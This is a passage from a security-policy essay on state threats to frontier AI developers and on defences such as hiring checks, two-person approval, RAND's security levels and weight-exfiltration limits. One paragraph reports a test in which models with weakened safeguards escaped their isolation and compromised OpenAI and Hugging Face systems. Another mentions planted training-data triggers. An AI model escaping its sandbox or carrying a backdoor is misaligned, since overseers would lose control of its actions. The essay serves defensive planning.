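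Sabotage is easy to rank first for Iran. The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* (2026) reports that Iran justified its July attack on Amazon in Bahrain by citing the American military's use of AI on Amazon's computers. That comes closer to naming AI as the offence than most of Iran's earlier statements. The lower places in Iran's ranking are guesses because there is so little evidence for any of them, and theft and poisoning could easily swap places.

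### If the states worked together

The ranking treats each state as if it acted alone, but there is evidence of cooperation, the best of it between Russia and Iran. A Ukrainian intelligence assessment reviewed by Reuters says that Russian satellites surveyed 46 sites in 11 Middle Eastern countries between 21 and 31 March, and that Iran attacked military bases among them within days. The assessment also found that Russian and Iranian hackers were working together, according to Ynet's *Russian satellites helped Iran target US and regional sites* (2026), which carries the Reuters report. Reuters could not confirm the assessment, and Ukraine has an interest in tying Russia to attacks on Americans. But Western and regional security sources told Reuters that Russia had shared imagery with Iran. In September two American officials told CNN that Russia had given Iran intelligence for strikes on US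 facilities, according to APA's *CNN* (2026).

Reuters lists military bases, airports and oil fields among the sites Russian satellites surveyed, but no data centres. The satellites passed over parts of the UAE twice in late March, and Iran published its map of Stargate UAE in April. That timing doesn't show that Russia supplied the map, because a building site that size is easy to see in commercial satellite images. Sabotage is already Iran's most likely route against frontier AI, and Russian help would make it more accurate.

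Russian help with hacking could change the order more. *Russian Cyber* (Soldatov and Borogan, 2026) reports that Iranian students attended a two-week hacking camp in Moscow in August, run by Positive Technologies and Russia's digital ministry. The United States has sanctioned Positive Technologies, saying that Russian intelligence services recruit at its events. If Russia taught Iranian hackers to stay hidden in a network as long as the SVR does, theft would become a realistic second route for Iran.

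There is much less evidence that Russian and North Korean hackers work together, even though North Korean soldiers have fought for Russia. Gen Digital found that a server it had linked to the Russian group Gamaredon on 24 July 2025 was hosting Lazarus malware four days later. The company had moderate confidence that the groups were cooperating, but both could have rented the same proxy or VPN. Trend Micro's *Russian Infrastructure Plays Crucial Role in North Korean Cybercrime Operations* traced North Korean activity to Russian internet addresses, which shows that the hackers work from or through Russia but not that Russian services give them tasks.

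ESET sees Belarus as a much clearer helper of Russia. In late May a Belarusian group used a wiper on a Ukrainian manufacturer, the first destructive attack by such a group that ESET had documented in Europe. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Belarusian hackers increasingly acting as proxies for Russia amid war in Ukraine* that even this attack is ambiguous, because the hackers may have used the wiper only to cover up their spying.

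For an AI company, the most worrying arrangement would be Russia ordering model weights and North Korean hackers stealing them. Having a buyer in advance would make the theft much more attractive to North Korea. A sign of this arrangement would be North Korean hackers going for the weights when they could have gone for the company's money or customers.

Criminals could help North Korea with extortion. South Korean researchers found that Lazarus and the ransomware group Gunra had attacked the same kinds of targets through the same software flaws, apparently with shared tools, according to The Record's *North Korea's Lazarus Group sharing tools with ransomware hackers*. An American company that would refuse to pay North Korea because of sanctions might pay a criminal gang if it didn't know that North Korea had done the break-in.

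China has the most to offer all three states and little reason to share its best technology with them. Its relations with Russia are less friendly in practice than in public. Chinese-speaking hackers have spied on dozens of Russian and Belarusian organisations since at least 2022 (Antoniuk, 2026, *Chinese-speaking hackers spied on dozens of organizations in Russia and Belarus*). The finding is more credible because it comes from Kaspersky, a Russian company that gains nothing politically by embarrassing China.

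Chinese developers already help the three states, without any agreement, by publishing models that are free to download. Those models may depend on American ones. In a joint advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese developers of training their models on billions of tokens taken from American models, and call this the core of the developers' strategy. American agencies have a motive to attribute Chinese success to copying, and Chinese engineers have done good work of their own. But if the accusation is even partly true, blocking the copying would leave Chinese models further behind. North Korean and Russian hackers would then have worse free models and more reason to steal American ones.

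## Which defences the record supports

Most of the hackers in these cases got in through an employee, an old password or a supplier, long before they reached anything valuable. Defences at those points would have stopped the most attacks, and many are cheap. Limits on data leaving a network cost more, but they still work once an intruder is inside. Punishing the attackers afterwards has the weakest record.

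### Hiring and fake recruiters

North Korea's remote workers depend on never meeting their employers. Their forged licences could pass a video call, and a background check on a stolen identity would have shown a real American with an ordinary history. Requiring new employees to collect their laptops in person would have stopped most of the hires in the American court cases. A helper could have gone in the worker's place, but colleagues would have seen a different face on the next video call.

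Company C, the California defence contractor, lost about $183,000 to three false employees. If bringing in a new hire for a day costs $1,000, that would have paid for about 183 visits. An AI developer would also have to require these visits in its contracts with outside programming firms, because it may never interview their staff.

At the third of its five security levels, RAND recommends background checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months for those who can access the weights. These checks are better suited to catching genuine employees who have turned against the company than people using false identities. RAND also cites a US defence department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, so an easy way to report concerns is probably more useful than another round of checks.

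Meeting people in person wouldn't have helped Binance, because its engineer was a genuine employee whom a fake recruiter had tricked. Allowing only approved programs to run on work computers should have blocked the tampered download in June. It might also have blocked the malware in September's job test, though malicious code can sometimes run inside an approved program. Developers would resent this restriction, because they install new tools constantly. RAND also doubts that popular machine-learning software would pass a strict review, because such software depends on so many other packages.

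A company could give its engineers a second computer, with no company credentials on it, for running other people's code. It could also promise not to punish anyone who reports a suspicious job test, since reporting one means admitting to job-hunting.

### Credentials, second approvals and AI agents

Microsoft could have kept the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, out of its executives' email by deleting an old test account and the access that went with it. This takes only staff time, but somebody has to look for forgotten accounts. Binance's mistake was leaving a powerful deployment token on an engineer's laptop, which the thieves took over nine days before the theft. Under RAND's third level, all access would lapse unless staff renewed it. If the token had expired within a day, the thieves would have had to steal another, which might have set off an alarm.

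RAND also recommends that two people approve any change to the code that handles or protects the weights. This would stop a lone insider, but it might not have stopped the Binance thieves. They controlled three engineers' computers, so they could have requested a change from one and approved it from another. RAND's fourth level adds a wait of at least 24 hours before a change takes effect, so that other staff can object. The thieves had nine days to spare, so the wait would have helped only if somebody was reading the pending requests.

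The Bybit thieves defeated multi-person approval by changing what the approvers saw on their screens, so a second approver needs to check the request on a separate system.

Two-person approval would probably have worked well at Stryker, if the attackers did use its management software to erase devices remotely. Few administrators need to erase thousands of computers at once, so asking a colleague first would add almost no work. Requiring approval for everyday tasks would add much more, and tired staff would start approving requests without reading them.

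Companies also need to limit what their own AI agents can do, so that intruders can't use them the way the Binance thieves used an internal tool. A safer agent would have its own account, open only the files its task requires, and need a person's consent before accessing a colleague's machine.

The network has to enforce these limits, because instructions are not enough to stop an agent that tries to get round them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal hacking test in which the company had reduced its models' safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised part of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The drawback of enforcing the limits this way is that agents can do less unsupervised work, which is much of the reason for having them.

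### Suppliers

RAND's third level requires every supplier that could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer. Anthropic fell short of that at least twice in 2026. Cathedral's AI agents got in through business software that Anthropic had bought. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how AI companies protect the models they use internally, describes a second case in April, when unauthorised users reportedly used access Anthropic had given a contractor to reach its restricted Mythos model on the day the company announced the model's limited release.

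Few small software firms could meet RAND's requirement, so a developer that enforced it would lose many of its suppliers. The developer could get some of the benefit by keeping research discussions out of third-party software, especially software that connects to many other systems.

An AI developer is also a supplier, so it has to protect its own updates. SolarWinds could have caught the SVR's tampering by building each release twice, on two separate systems, and comparing the results. The SVR would then have had to break into both. The makers of M.E.Doc, the Ukrainian accounting program, needed the more basic defence of keeping their servers up to date.

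### Limits on data leaving a network

If an intruder reaches the weights anyway, the developer can still slow the copying. A one-terabyte weights file, for example, contains 8,000 gigabits, since a byte is eight bits.

At 1 gigabit per second: 8,000 ÷ 1 = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

At 1 gigabyte per hour: 1,000 ÷ 1 = 1,000 hours, or about 42 days.

The faster theft could be over before the security team had organised a response. The slower one would take six weeks, and the team would have that long to notice it. In nine days, the time that the Binance thieves waited, an intruder copying at the slower rate would get 216 gigabytes, about a fifth of the model.

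RAND's own examples are much stricter. A server on which researchers run their own code might send out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, so the terabyte would take 285 years. Alternatively, up to 50 approved researchers' accounts could each have a quota of one gigabyte a month. Stealing the terabyte would then take 83 years through one account, or 20 months through all 50.

The thief may not need the whole file. RAND warns that a model can still work well if each weight takes up half a byte, which would halve the 20 months needed to steal a model that uses one byte per weight. Some models consist of partly separate sections, and even a quarter of such a model might be dangerous. Hackers using all 50 accounts could steal a quarter of the smaller file in two and a half months. The quotas therefore protect well against one bad employee but less well against hackers who spread from account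 to account. RAND advises companies to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

Limits on the servers that answer customers are much harder to set. RAND's fourth level caps everything leaving a protected system at about 5% of the weights' size a year, which is 50 gigabytes for this model. At two kilobytes an answer, that allows 25 million answers a year, or about 68,000 a day, far fewer than a popular chatbot gives. A company could spread the work over many protected systems, each with its own cap, but a thief who broke into many of them could then collect a different piece of the model from each.

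This may be why the experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about rate limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Research would also suffer, because many popular tools for debugging a model or studying its inner workings need to read all the weights.

Upload limits don't protect research, because an attacker could copy out the two-megabyte training system from the earlier example in five hours even at 400 kilobytes an hour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, giving each employee only the parts of the research their work requires. At their third level, this means classifying documents by sensitivity and dividing up the network. The top two levels add shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

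The top levels of security would slow research down. If they made a company's research 10% slower, the company would lose about five weeks a year, or a fifth of the roughly six-month lead that American developers have over Chinese ones. That is probably too long a delay to accept just to keep research from Russia, which could use only part of it, so a company would need to be worried about China to accept it.

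### RAND's five levels and where developers stand

RAND combines these measures into five levels, each including everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Meant to stop | Typical measures | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights, access logs, a second login check | Little, since much of it comes with ordinary cloud services |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who put in moderate effort | Weights only on servers, physical security keys, outside testing, staff on call at all hours | Modest, mostly good practice applied everywhere |
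| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Two-person approval, background checks, at most 20 people able to copy the weights | A security team of two dozen or 5% of staff, whichever is larger |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state groups | Weights in physically separate systems, a hardware cap on output, no phones nearby | A security team of about 100 that can overrule product managers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | Weights on an isolated network, no more than 50 gigabytes leaving it a month, supervised access for everyone | New hardware and probably government help |

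In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now offers a first version of detailed requirements for AI data centres at that level. Experts broadly agreed with RAND about the first two levels but not about the top two. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

Companies say little about their position on this scale. Anthropic has said that it meets its own standard, which should protect its weights against most attackers but not against state programmes that specifically target the company. That sounds like SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the leading developers broadly at SL3. It credits Anthropic with two steps towards SL4, allowing only approved software to run and limiting outgoing traffic. However, Anthropic enforces the traffic limit in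 the network, while SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. OpenAI may be doing something similar, but it has published less.

The security reviews that the Financial Times reported on 4 December put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) puts both below it, but most other accounts, including EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), put them at or just below it. "Just below" seems fair for Anthropic, because a company that fully met SL3 would hold its contractors to its own standard, and the April incident suggests that Anthropic didn't. Anthropic also exposed the source code of its Claude Code tool by mistake in March, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

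SL3 would stop many Iranian operations but not North Korea's or Russia's best ones, which SL4 is meant to stop. Moving everything to SL4 would take a long time, so the essay proposes starting with models that companies use only internally. These include versions without safeguards, and some are more capable than any model on sale. They also serve far fewer people than a public chatbot, so SL4's cap on output would interfere much less with their use.

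Nobody has settled who should decide how secure a developer must be. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety policies, but the companies wrote these themselves and can change them. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington should treat the security of AI laboratories as a matter of national security, not a private business decision. There is a good economic reason to do so, because a developer counts the sales it loses when thieves take a model but not the harm to the hospitals and power companies they attack with it.

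The SVR used SolarWinds to break into nine federal agencies, so government control does not guarantee good security. The government could probably help most by vetting staff, sharing intelligence about planned attacks, and testing defences with people who have carried out such attacks for a state. OpenAI asks governments to require developers, and the companies that host or deploy models, to secure their systems. Such a rule would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so OpenAI gives up little by asking for it.

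### Protecting data centres

Building out of Iran's range would have prevented all the damage to Amazon's data centres, but it would also have slowed service for Gulf customers and meant giving up the region's money and cheap energy. Since the strikes, Amazon has in effect chosen distance by telling customers to move their data to other regions, according to Tom's Hardware.

Keeping a copy in another region is the cheapest protection, and it would have saved the data that Amazon's customers permanently lost. An AI developer can store a spare copy of its weights for almost nothing, but the developer's own upload limits would slow the transfer. At one gigabyte an hour, backing up the one-terabyte model would take 42 days. RAND proposes a separate approved route, in which several people, including a senior executive, agree to each full copy.

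Spare computing capacity costs far more than spare storage. A developer that trains on five equal sites could keep a sixth in reserve, but that would add 20% to its hardware bill. At the price of Stargate UAE, each idle gigawatt would cost $30 billion. Few companies would pay that, so most would have to rent replacement chips after a strike or wait for repairs.

The UAE is considering more expensive options for the Stargate campus, including spreading out the buildings, burying them and adding air defences. The evidence best supports spreading them out, because Iran hit only a few of Amazon's sites at a time. But Amazon's separate zones in the UAE were not enough when drones reached two of them, so the distance between sites matters as well as their number. Burying a building should protect it from drones, but it also slows construction and makes cooling harder.

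Air defence would have helped most on 1 March, but no company can supply its own. Governments have a limited stock of interceptors and have to choose between guarding data centres and guarding airports, oil terminals and military bases. A data centre near a military base may get protection without paying for it, but may also attract more missiles.

Insurance would compensate the owners of a destroyed data centre but would not replace the lost computing capacity. If insurers thought Stargate UAE's $30 billion first phase had a one in fifty chance of being destroyed each year, the expected loss would be $600 million a year, and a commercial insurer would charge more than that. A Gulf government could insure the site instead, which would encourage construction but leave the buildings just as easy to hit.

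None of this is a priority for data centres in the United States while it is at peace with Russia and North Korea. Hired arsonists are a greater risk to sites in Poland or Germany, where a guarded substation and a spare transformer would be much better value than air defence.

### Keeping planted text out of answers

Developers can remove propaganda sites from training data, as the developers of TildeOpen did with the Pravda network. A list of banned sites is easy to apply but misses copies on other sites, which made up most of the propaganda Waight and colleagues found in Chinese data. Comparing text with known state articles would catch more of these copies. It would also remove some honest journalism that quotes those articles at length, so developers would have to accept that loss or check the doubtful cases.

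A developer can also use an exclusion list to stop a chatbot from reading certain sites when it searches the web. GDI tested this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. But the answers agreed with the claim in question about as often in both conditions, 10 times out of 34 in one and 13 in the other.

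The test was too small to rule out a fairly large benefit from the list. With 34 answers in each condition, chance alone could produce a gap of about 20 percentage points. Answers to the same question also vary a lot. When GDI asked Mistral's model eight times whether Russia had taken the village of Volnoye, the answers ranged from presenting it as a fact to finding no evidence for it.

Still, a small effect would be unsurprising, because the same stories keep appearing on new sites. GDI suggests a dynamic list, which would need constant updating.

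Training the chatbot to handle weak sources well may do more. When Claude repeated a claim, it also flagged or contradicted it 60% of the time, compared with 20% for Mistral, although both could search the web. A chatbot that names its source and adds that no independent outlet has confirmed the story helps the user judge it. But it would sound just as doubtful about a true story that only one small local newspaper had covered.

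Governments and journalists can also fill data voids, as the Danish military did when it denied the story of the invented pilot. A denial takes very little effort, though somebody first has to notice the story. News publishers could help by letting AI companies' crawlers read their sites again, but many would want payment.

The defences against a contractor planting a hidden trigger in training examples are the same as for theft. They are checking who the contractors are and having a second person review what they submit. An exclusion list would do little against such a trigger.

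### Account checks and shared threat reports

AI companies can ask customers to prove who they are. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, and OpenAI offers its most permissive hacking models only to defenders it has vetted. Such checks should keep out a spy with a false name and a new credit card. Checking every customer this thoroughly would drive away small businesses, students and people with good reasons to want privacy, so strict checks make sense only for the most dangerous models.

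Account checks do less against hijacked accounts because the named customer is real, so the company has to look at behaviour. RAND recommends counting suspicious requests across all users in a given period, as well as for each user, to detect many accounts working on one task. Counting this way would easily catch the thousands of similar prompts from APT45, a North Korean group, even if the group divided them among a hundred accounts.

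If AI companies shared email addresses, server addresses and payment details as soon as they banned somebody, they could piece together operations that hackers had split between several companies' models. For example, another company could have checked its logs for the server address that the Iranian group MuddyWater pasted into Gemini. Employers could benefit too, because Anthropic saw the invented careers that North Korean workers used to apply for jobs, and a recruiter would want to know the names attached to them.

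Sharing reports costs little money, but companies would be passing on information about customers who may be innocent and telling rivals about their own security problems. The better account checks and shared reports work, the more reason hackers have to switch to running models on their own machines.

### Indictments, sanctions and seizures

Prosecutions have put American helpers of North Korea's remote workers in prison, but most of the workers, and the Russian officers charged over NotPetya, remain out of reach of US law enforcement. It is also unclear whether the prison sentences deter other helpers. The FBI found more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas five months after a judge sentenced Kejia Wang, one of the helpers, to nine years, though some of the farms may have started before the sentencing.

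Sanctions have no better record, since the SVR and Handala both carried on after the United States sanctioned them. Sandworm, the GRU unit behind NotPetya, became more careful with BadRabbit in October 2017, but that was months before the American sanctions.

Seizing the money has worked best. On 12 November 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced court orders to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the coins stolen from Binance, about 19% of the total. It also seized cloud servers used in FaceStealer, a scheme in which North Korean hackers exploit people's trust in video calls. The hackers had taken more than $400 million in 18 months, and their targets included people who work on open-source software that AI developers rely on. Disrupting the scheme may therefore have protected some AI companies by accident.

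Eleven days later the government asked a court for permanent ownership of more than $1.1 billion, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). The department said American agencies had by then helped freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion. The Secret Service identified and froze some of the coins within minutes, and that speed mattered a great deal.

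North Korea still had access to more than half of what it stole, and Greig (2026), in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft*, reports that the hackers were continuing to launder it. If the operation cost $10 million, the authorities would have had to recover more than 99.8% of the coins for North Korea to lose money. Freezing half of every haul would still be worth doing because it returns money to victims and keeps it out of weapons programmes, but it is very unlikely to persuade North Korea to stop.

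Seizing a hacker's server doesn't help a developer whose weights have been stolen, because police can't know how many other copies exist. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work at the right points in the supply chain after a developer has published its weights. But a thief who needs only 16 chips to run a trillion-parameter model would be much harder to stop that way than a company training a new model.

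Governments could instead threaten buyers of stolen weights with sanctions. A Chinese cloud company with foreign customers might refuse to use the weights if doing so meant losing access to American banks. Sberbank has much less to lose because the United States has already sanctioned it, so the threat would work best against the buyers who need the weights least.

A developer can also make a stolen model less valuable. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can give it to defenders as soon as it learns of the theft, so that they can fix the flaws before the thieves exploit them. The developer gives up control over its release schedule, and the defence depends on discovering the theft quickly. One way to do that is to leave a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, with an alarm that goes off if anyone opens it. RAND includes such decoys at SL3, although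 many experts think they don't work.
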